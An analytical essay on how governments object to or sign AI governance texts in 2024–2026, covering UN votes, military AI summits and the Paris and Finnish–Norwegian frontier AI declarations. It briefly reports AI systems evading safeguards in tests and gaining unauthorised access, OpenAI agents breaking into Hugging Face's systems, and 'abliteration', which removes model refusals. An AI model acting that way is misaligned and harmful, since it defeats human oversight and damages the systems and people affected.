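A government that dislikes a summit declaration can leave its name off the list of supporters. UN General Assembly resolutions have no such list, so a government that objects to one has to say or do something, and UN records usually show what it said or did.

### How a state objects in the General Assembly

An objector can propose an amendment, first in the private drafting sessions and then, if the sponsors refuse, in the meeting itself. In November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, rejected an amendment to a trade text by 110 votes to 50, with five abstentions. Ireland complained that the amendment contained disputed language aimed at the EU's carbon charge on imports, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A vote on an amendment shows exactly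 which words a government wants and how many others agree.

Any member can also ask for a recorded vote, which prevents adoption by consensus and puts each state's choice on record. The objector can then vote against or abstain. Abstentions don't count towards the result, so a text can pass even if most of those taking part did not support it. Members can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs. In autumn 2025 the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, put 49 of its 63 drafts to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Delegations requested 160 votes in all on whole proposals or parts of them.

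Delegations may explain their votes before or after the voting. They can also join a consensus but dissociate themselves from part of the text, which puts their objection to specific wording on record and leaves the text unchanged. In 2025, the United States joined consensus on a resolution about a UN cybersecurity working group, but repeated its "strong disassociation" from paragraphs 9, 12, 28, 43(d) and 53(a) of the group's report. It objected to the report's mentions of gender and the UN's development goals, which it said "have no place in a report on cyberspace stability".

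### Four texts that passed without a vote

The United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024, as China News Service reported. China led a second in July, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, and it also passed without a vote. The two rivals co-sponsored each other's resolutions, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Co-sponsoring shows more support than staying silent, because a state has to ask to be named on the draft. Agreement was easier because both texts covered only non-military uses, a limit that the Paris drafters later put in a footnote.

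The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted with its annexes, without a vote, in September 2024. Before the adoption, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment about non-interference in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly should not consider the amendment, and 143 members voted for the motion, seven voted against and 15 abstained. Russia's objection was precise, but it concerned the pact as a whole rather than the Compact's passages on AI.

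Resolution 79/325, which created the scientific panel and the global dialogue, passed on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises the meeting. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but still wanted strong capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus.

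The American delegation did object to a different text that day. It called a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The UN's summary includes no American objection to the panel or the dialogue. The summary is not an official record, so the delegation may have stated reservations that it omits, but the delegation let the AI resolution pass.

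### The vote on the panel's members

Less than six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the panel's 40 experts. According to the United Nations, 117 countries voted in favour and two against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

The American delegate objected to the "establishment" of the panel "as currently constituted", although the Assembly had already decided in August to establish it. She also urged the UN to concentrate on its "core missions" instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel cannot regulate anything, since its task is to summarise existing research once a year. She did not criticise any of the experts, and her argument about the UN's role would have applied to any group of experts.

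Ukraine's objection was much narrower. Its delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who he said helped manage a large state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine had also joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel. Its position had almost nothing in common with that of the United States, though the tally alone might suggest partial agreement.

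Governments that voted in favour also made demands in their speeches. The United Kingdom wanted the experts to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. Mexico regretted that the vote covered the list as a whole.

The tally includes only 121 of the UN's 193 members. The other 72 did not necessarily object, because some delegations skip meetings and a state that owes two full years of dues can lose its vote.

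### Votes on weapons and on a Russian draft

Consensus has been harder to reach when a text covers weapons or when its sponsor is controversial. The table lists five recorded votes on AI from December 2025 to November 2026. The figures for weapons are from the full Assembly and differ slightly from the earlier committee votes.

| Text | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
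| Military AI and international security | 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
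| Members of the scientific panel | 12 February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |
| Russian draft on AI governance (Second Committee) | November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | Japan, Norway, Paraguay, Switzerland and others |

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the United States supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025 it voted no, alongside Russia and North Korea. The new text provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States said, without citing a specific paragraph, that this risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and over American "warfighters". It added that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", and a summit in Spain gave it an opportunity to do so within three months.

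Mexico and five other countries proposed the nuclear resolution, and Bolivia and Brazil were among its additional sponsors, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces its main paragraph, in which the Assembly "demands" that humans keep "control and oversight" over the systems used to command nuclear weapons until states eliminate those weapons. Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. The Singapore research institute RSIS found in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so the other three (China, India and Pakistan) must have abstained.

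The United States voted against this text but did not mention it when explaining its votes on nuclear weapons. It did give reasons concerning four other texts. It abstained on one of them, a Japanese-backed disarmament plan, because of several paragraphs, including those on gender and development goals. It referred readers to a joint statement with the United Kingdom and France for its position on further resolutions.

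States also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a large majority in the Assembly is not enough to start negotiations there. In December 2025 the Assembly called on the treaty's members to finish the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly's next resolution, in autumn 2026, had almost as much support, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the treaty's review conference that November left it unclear whether binding negotiations would begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

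The Russian draft had the narrowest result, and its opponents included several supporters of a UN role in AI. Under the draft, members would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development, and address support for the panel and the dialogue. The EU had welcomed both bodies, but Ireland, speaking on its behalf, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected to the content, saying the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

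Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, interpreted the Western opposition differently. He told the news agency RIA Novosti that the supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. But this does not explain the 47 abstentions. Zambia, for example, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue.

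### China and the nuclear clause in Seoul

Outside the UN, governments have discussed military AI at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments endorse the summit declarations by signing them, as they do at the civilian AI summits.

| Summit | Governments endorsing | United States | China | Clause on human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
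| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No | No |

The Seoul figure is from the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Lee's Reuters article *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reports that 96 countries sent government representatives, so about a third of them are not on the list. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) names India and Israel among those missing. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

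Much of the press coverage linked China's refusal to one clause. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), which governments endorsed in Seoul, calls it "especially crucial" that humans stay involved in, and in control of, every action critical to "informing and executing" a state's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France, but not China, had used almost the same words in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

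China never said that this clause was the problem. When a state television reporter asked about China's participation the day after the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed principles such as prudence and "developing AI for good" and said other parties had recognised them well, but did not mention the Seoul text (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately reply to questions from the news agency AFP.

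Some evidence suggests that the clause mattered. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted at the time that the White House had already described China as unwilling to make such a commitment. The clause was also among the main additions since the summit in The Hague, whose text China had endorsed.

However, two months after Seoul, Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made the statement. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

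In Lima the leaders spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. The Seoul clause also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision, which could include analysing satellite images or detecting an incoming attack. A military that wants to use AI for early warning could therefore accept the Lima sentence more easily. China also negotiated that one sentence directly with its main rival, whereas in Seoul it would have joined a long text at a summit hosted by an American ally.

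Other passages in the Seoul text may also have put China off. Governments acknowledged an American-led declaration on military AI and called for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". China, which is under American export controls, could have read that phrase as support for those controls, although the text adds that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. No Chinese official has publicly raised either passage.

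### A Coruña without the clause

The text from the third summit, held in Spain on 4 and 5 February 2026, does not mention nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, and this time neither did the United States. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the final day. More joined afterwards, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45.

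RSIS found the clause's removal unsurprising, on the grounds that nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. But the United States and the United Kingdom had accepted the clause in Seoul, so possession of nuclear weapons does not by itself explain the removal. Dropping the clause also did not win China's support, if that was the drafters' aim.

The wording on human control also became softer. In Seoul, governments had mentioned "human judgement and control over the use of force". Under the A Coruña text, published by REAIM, AI systems that advise on decisions "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances. Elsewhere the text is more specific than its predecessor, with recommendations for audit trails, incident reports and a responsible official in each relevant department.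 It also lists "loss of control" among the risks, a phrase missing from the Paris and New Delhi texts.

That specificity may have reduced the number of signatures. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates gave a reason unrelated to the text, saying that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not observe them.

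The published accounts give no official American reason. Before the summit, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* said that the United States would not actively drive the discussions as it had in the past.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Chinese delegation's account. The delegation's leader, Li Chijiang, said that weapon systems must "always remain under human control", which is firmer than anything in the text China declined. He also wanted the UN to play its "due role". Geopolitechs also cites Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, who thought China found the phrase "responsible use" too vague and feared that the framework would preserve a Western lead. Jin also wrote that China wanted to avoid unreasonable constraints, and that the text was too weak to be worth signing. These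 complaints are in tension with each other, as were the British ones about the Paris statement, and they are a journalist's interpretation, not official policy.

The United Kingdom endorsed the A Coruña text although the United States did not. This is evidence against the idea that the UK always follows the United States when both must decide whether to endorse a declaration, though a refusal in A Coruña would have attracted far less attention than one in Paris.

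### Clause, forum or government?

UN procedure produces more precise objections than the military summits do, when governments use it fully. American diplomats cited by number the paragraphs they objected to in the cybersecurity report, and Ukraine limited its complaint to one member of a panel of 40. At the military summits, neither the United States nor China has publicly identified a sentence it could not accept. A UN delegation is expected to speak because its vote will be recorded anyway, while a government that doesn't sign a summit declaration can leave others to guess why. But a UN vote sometimes reveals no more about a government's objections than a missing signature does, as the American vote on nuclear command shows.

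The change of administration explains the US record on military AI better than the wording of the texts does. The United States supported the UN resolution and the Seoul text under President Biden, then opposed a similar resolution and did not join the A Coruña text under President Trump. In 2025 it said it objected to the UN as the forum, but the A Coruña summit was the kind of engagement "outside the UN" that it had said it would welcome.

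However, US positions did not depend only on which administration was in office. The Trump administration was hostile to UN control of AI but still chose between texts. It let the panel's founding resolution pass in August 2025, then voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. That same month it declined the A Coruña text and signed the far less demanding New Delhi declaration.

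The clause or the forum must explain more in the United Kingdom's case, because the same government endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in Seoul and voted against the UN's version a year later. The UN text uses a stronger verb, "demands", and applies to whole command systems. It also comes from countries without nuclear weapons, several of which want to abolish them. China's leadership also stayed the same between its signature in The Hague and its refusals in Seoul and A Coruña. The nuclear clause could explain the refusal in Seoul but not the one in A Coruña.

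## Smaller groups and stronger wording in 2026

A government that wants specific wording can give up on getting everyone's signature, show its text to governments that are likely to agree, and publish it under whatever names it collects. India did the opposite in New Delhi in February 2026, when it left out nearly everything that anyone might refuse and gathered 90 countries. Later that year, four smaller groups signed narrower texts. The United States and China used this method in the summer to promote economic growth and a new international organisation. The other two texts concern the dangers of frontier AI. Norway and Finland led one in September, and France led the other in November.

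The drawback is that the governments with the most influence over a problem can stay away. The United States and China have the most influence over frontier AI, and neither signed the September or November text.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In mid-September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with colleagues abroad about AI. The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, had publicly warned about how fast the technology was developing. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes Støre comparing AI with the arms industry. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of defence companies had said they were losing control of what they produced.

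On 21 September, five days after that article appeared, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal. If warnings like Hubinger's prompted it, drafting the text and collecting the signatures took about two weeks. The appeal's short length, about 250 words, must have helped.

The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In earlier declarations governments had written that risks "may" arise. Here the leaders describe things that have already happened. AI systems have got around the safeguards in tests, made use of security flaws and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They go on to say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and then make three requests:

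- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models reach certain levels of capability.

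These are the boldest demands in any of the year's joint texts, but the leaders commit themselves to less than the press coverage suggested. The word "mandatory" is in the request to companies. A company can make a test compulsory for its own staff, but only a government can make it compulsory for the company. The request to governments does not mention legislation, so a leader could sign without promising a law. The third request is about an ambitious institution, but its verb, "explore", is one of the weakest available.

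Reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list names 22 people from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries plus the Commission in the copy that the Netherlands published a day later. The list was still open, so one more country may have signed overnight, or the count may include the Commission twice.

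The United Kingdom is not on the launch list, and Stanciuc names it among the absentees, along with the United States, China, France, Japan and India. That week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. His government may have preferred not to endorse a text that these two main parties had not accepted, though Burnham is not known to have given this as a reason.

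The American absence fits existing policy. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. A federal testing centre also has agreements with several large developers to evaluate models before release. The United States thus already had early access to models and some testing, and it would have found the word "mandatory" and the new institution hardest to accept.

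Some governments outside the rich world accepted the strong wording. Kenya and South Africa signed, perhaps because the leaders twice addressed the worry that safety rules would shut poorer countries out. The leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. South Africa and Türkiye had not signed the much milder New Delhi declaration.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

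On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, company leaders and researchers, some of them by video. France published the text they produced as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government called it the "Paris Declaration".

Its list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four research or advocacy groups, and notes that the text was still open. The next morning, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies:

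- The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are the additions.
- The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is on the Canadian list but not on this one. It may have withdrawn, or somebody may have left it out by mistake.

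Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone), but the first list has only 20 entries for about fifty participants. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent was a natural choice because the June executive order gave his department a leading role in the American arrangement for early access to models. It is not clear whether France asked him to sign, whether it invited China, or whether any other government was asked and refused.

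Nobody appears to have published a draft, so the bargaining has to be inferred from the finished text. In the French and Dutch copies, the participants want quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". Canada's copy, posted earlier the same day, lacks the word "verification", so the drafters probably added it late. Canada probably did not object, because its prime minister had accepted the same word in the September call.

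France also chose carefully which earlier work to cite. The participants credit the September call and the safety promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024, but not the Paris statement of 2025 or the New Delhi declaration. They also credit the Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative under which AI developers report on how they manage risks. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian, five months earlier, had not mentioned that process. France needed only willing signatories, so it could restore a reference that the G7, which includes the United States, had left out.

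The wording on safety is more direct than in any earlier summit declaration. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on two kinds of danger. One is "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. At Bletchley Park, governments had written of "unintended issues of control". The word "risk" was dropped in New Delhi, but it appears 13 times in the Paris Declaration and five times in the much shorter September call.

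The declaration leaves out the other subjects that caused disputes in 2025. It has no clause on electricity, water or emissions, and it uses "environment" only in the phrase "an environment conducive to research". It does not mention diversity, gender or the UN's development goals, and it refers to the UN only when citing a Security Council meeting. France had refused to drop such passages in February 2025. This time it left them out, but the United States still did not sign. Of the American objections that newspapers reported in 2025, only the one to catastrophic risks could still apply to this text.

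The United Kingdom signed, although the United States did not. In 2025 the British government had complained that the Paris statement avoided "harder questions around national security", and the new declaration addresses at least two, cyberattacks and weapons. Signing it therefore fits Britain's official objections of 2025 better than signing the New Delhi declaration did. But Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister since then, which may explain the change as much as the new wording does. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

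### Who commits and who only recognises

The declaration's verbs differ in strength depending on whether the subject is "we", "policy makers" or "developers of frontier models".

| Subject | Who | Verb | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying safety standards | All | "commit to ensure" | Covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Publishing test results | All | "agree to publish" | "non-sensitive findings" |
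| Disclosing capabilities and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Nothing |
| Outside evaluation of models | Developers | "commit to" support | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Means of shutting models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Operations "within their control" |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge" the risk | Benefits of open models to be preserved |
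| Monitoring and testing inside the company | Developers | "recognize the importance" | – |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Concerns about "systemic risks", on reasonable grounds |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Laws should also give companies legal certainty |
| Reporting of serious incidents | All | "recognize the value" | Existing arrangements come first |

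The shutdown clause is the firmest new promise. Developers are to have fail-safe mechanisms that work during training and internal use as well as after release. The clause covers only operations "within their control", which is reasonable because a company cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines. But the clause therefore offers little protection against a dangerous open model.

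For open models, the signatories only acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's internal numerical values so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Several signatory companies publish or host open models, so a stronger verb would have affected them directly.

The clause on outside evaluation has the most qualifiers. Developers support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Two people may have asked for softer wording at different times, or the drafters may have been careless. A developer that does not want outside testers can say that testing would not be appropriate or is not part of its existing practices. In the September call, evaluators were to have "sufficient access to assess risks", but the Paris signatories dropped that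 condition and the word "mandatory".

The paragraph on incident reporting opens strongly, saying that all the signatories "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detail is weaker. The signatories only recognise the value of improving present arrangements and of finding out whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" and how much it should cover. Presumably the wording was a compromise between those who wanted a mechanism and those who were not ready to accept one.

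Governments have lighter obligations than companies. Acting alone, they make one firm promise, on whistleblowers, and recognise one need, on liability. Developers must disclose what they know about their models' dangers and build the means to stop them.

### Companies as signatories

When France corrected the list of signatories to its 2025 statement, it removed Hugging Face and other organisations that were neither states nor bodies made up of states. In November 2026 it listed companies and governments together as signatories of one text. Including companies makes practical sense, because a government cannot promise that a laboratory will be able to shut down a model in training unless it has a law requiring this, while the laboratory can make the commitment directly. Signing also commits companies whose own government has not signed, such as the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

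However, some sentences are hard to interpret because companies and governments signed them jointly, and each signatory can adopt the least demanding reading. "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" requires companies to obey the standards and governments to enforce them. If a country has no such standards, neither has anything to do. "Our evaluations" could mean the tests that developers run on their own models, those run by public institutes, or both.

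It is also uncertain which of the nine companies the developers' clauses cover. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly build frontier models, but Synthesia makes video avatars, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting models that others have built. Hugging Face has its own reason to care about incident reports, because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems earlier in the year.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism is fair in that the signatories set no deadline, named nobody to check on them and agreed no shared limits on risk. Sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, went further on limits in Seoul in 2024, each promising to define for itself the level of risk it would not accept. But the promise on shutdown is specific enough for an outsider to ask a company whether it has kept it, unlike anything in the New Delhi text.

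American companies may have found signing easy because they had made similar promises to President Trump in September, when they agreed to work with independent auditors. If so, the declaration required little new from them, but it extended part of that domestic arrangement to governments and companies elsewhere.

### The same method in Washington and Shanghai

The US State Department presented its own text on 25 June 2026, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. It is a joint political statement that favours economic growth. Jacob Helberg, the senior official who unveiled it, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly as something to restrict, according to IANS. Deputy secretary of state Christopher Landau told the summit that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in China's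 planned organisation.

Landau said on the day that more than 20 countries were in support, while Tanner and colleagues later counted the United States and 34 others. Some countries probably signed after the speeches, as happened in New Delhi. The United States made its offer to "free market nations", which deliberately excluded China.

Three weeks later, on 16 July, China obtained 29 signatures in Shanghai for an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States and its Western allies are not among the founders. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, posed for photographs with the signatories, which helped China present the organisation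 as a complement to the UN.

The Shanghai text is an agreement to found an organisation, not a declaration. Such agreements are normally treaties, which often need ratification by governments and give the new body a legal existence, members and a headquarters. Signing it is a larger step than signing the American statement, even if the members' commitments are unclear. No country had formally announced its membership before the ceremony.

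### Do more signatures mean vaguer wording?

The table compares these four texts with the New Delhi declaration and a statement that the United Kingdom and Norway signed three days after the Paris meeting.

| Text (2026) | Governments | What the signatories say they will do | Position on an international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February | 90 countries and the EU | Foster "shared understanding" of AI | None |
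| Statement on AI opportunity, June | 35 countries | Take a pro-growth approach to AI | American officials reject UN governance |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organisation, July | 29 countries | Found an organisation in Shanghai | Creates one |
| Call for Control, September | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Almost nothing beyond what they ask of all governments | "explore creating" one |
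| Paris Declaration, November | 9 countries, with 9 companies | Publish test results, protect whistleblowers, and (companies) be able to shut models down | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| UK–Norway statement, November | 2 countries | "explore collaboration" in six areas | Promote "complementary and interoperable" governance |

The multilateral texts at the two ends of the list show the expected trade-off between the number of governments and the number of promises. The New Delhi declaration is backed by ten times as many governments as the Paris one but contains far fewer promises.

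The pattern does not hold between those extremes. Fifteen of the 20 countries that launched the September call, including Germany, Australia, Spain and Singapore, are not on the Paris list. They had already endorsed mandatory testing and the idea of an international institution, both of which the Paris signatories left out, so they probably did not find the Paris wording too strong. More probably, they were not at the meeting or had not obtained clearance at home. The Paris list was short partly because France published it within hours. It grew by half overnight without any known change to the commitments.

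The effect of wording is clearer for France, Japan and the United Kingdom. All three were absent from the September call but signed in Paris seven weeks later. They evidently did not object to naming loss of control as a danger. The Paris text no longer included mandatory testing or a new institution, though the companies' presence and France's role as host may also have mattered.

The smallest group produced one of the weakest texts. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two friendly governments "committed to explore collaboration" in "potential areas". The statement names the AI institutes and cybersecurity agencies that will talk to each other, and the military units that might develop AI together. But it also says that it creates no rights or obligations, which most AI declarations do not say, and that the work depends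 on "available resources". Having few signatories made it easy to name specific organisations but did not make either side promise more.

A larger group has also produced more precise wording on the hardest question, thresholds for severe risk. In Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on these thresholds and set a date for proposals. The nine governments in Paris set neither thresholds nor dates.

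A specific clause deters only the governments that would have to act on it. Sierra Leone could accept detailed promises about training runs and shutdown mechanisms because it would have to do almost nothing to keep them, and Rwanda was in much the same position in Seoul. Fifty countries without frontier developers could probably agree on very strict rules for frontier AI. Agreement is harder for the few governments that would have to impose those rules on important companies, and counting signatories obscures this because it weights every country equally.

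### Countries that signed texts with different aims

Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica at the Washington summit in June, where American officials attacked the idea of global governance. In September the leaders of all four endorsed the call for UN members to explore a new international institution. All four had thus joined an American project whose sponsors dislike what these leaders later asked for, though joining Pax Silica does not prove that they also signed the statement on AI opportunity.

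The overlap continued in November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that officials from ten countries signed another American-led text, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories included Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had launched the September call. Japan and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco and Paris texts within about a week of each other.

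Most of these positions are compatible because the texts deal with different problems. Pax Silica is about the supply of chips and minerals, and the San Francisco text is about keeping technology away from rivals and thieves. A government can want secure supplies and also want someone to test AI models. The texts also overlap somewhat on security, since a stolen model could lead to the "dangerous misuse" in the Paris text.

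Smaller countries have another reason to sign on both sides because they depend on American frontier models. Members of Pax Silica had worried in the summer about losing access to these models. Membership may help them keep that access, and the September call gives them some say over how safe the models are. The timing also matters, because the warnings from inside AI companies that prompted Støre to act came more than two months after the Washington summit.

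The verb "explore" is weak enough that a leader can agree to it without committing to create an institution. Joining an American supply-chain group doesn't oblige a country to oppose the institution either. Germany and the Netherlands would therefore have to choose only if UN members began to negotiate a founding text, because Washington would then probably press its partners to stay out.

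## What the wording changes afterwards

A verb such as "explore" or "commit" matters only if somebody later acts on it, and governments rarely report how they followed up on a summit declaration. The promises of 2023 to 2025 are now old enough to check. Some led to a report, a database or a company policy, while others lapsed without anyone cancelling them. It is harder to tell whether a declaration caused a result or only included a project that was already planned.

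### The scientific report from Bletchley Park

The longest-lived result of the summits is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI. At Bletchley Park, governments supported building a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks. The next day, the British hosts announced that the countries present had agreed to back such a report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, describes the planned report as part of the declaration's commitment.

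The United Kingdom commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and provided a secretariat. It wanted the report before the next summit, in Seoul, but only an interim version was ready by then. The first full edition came out a week before the Paris summit and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and that 29 nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated somebody to its advisory panel.

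The declaration helped bring about the report, because a purely British project would probably have had more trouble getting a nominee from China. The UK government says on its *International AI Safety Report* page that the first edition "delivers on that mandate" from Bletchley Park. But the mandate didn't fund staff, and one government had to decide separately to commission and run the report.

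Signing at Bletchley Park also did not guarantee that a country would stay in the project. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* lists China but not the United States among the panel members. Bengio has said that American officials commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final one. The report came out anyway, and he presented it at the New Delhi summit.

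### Two promises about thresholds

In Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies made parallel promises about severe risks. No later summit declaration contains the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before the Paris summit. The ministers had not assigned anyone in particular to write the proposals.

The companies' promise was more definite. By the Paris summit, each was to set its own thresholds and publish a safety framework explaining how it would identify and handle severe risks. As quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total later reached 20.

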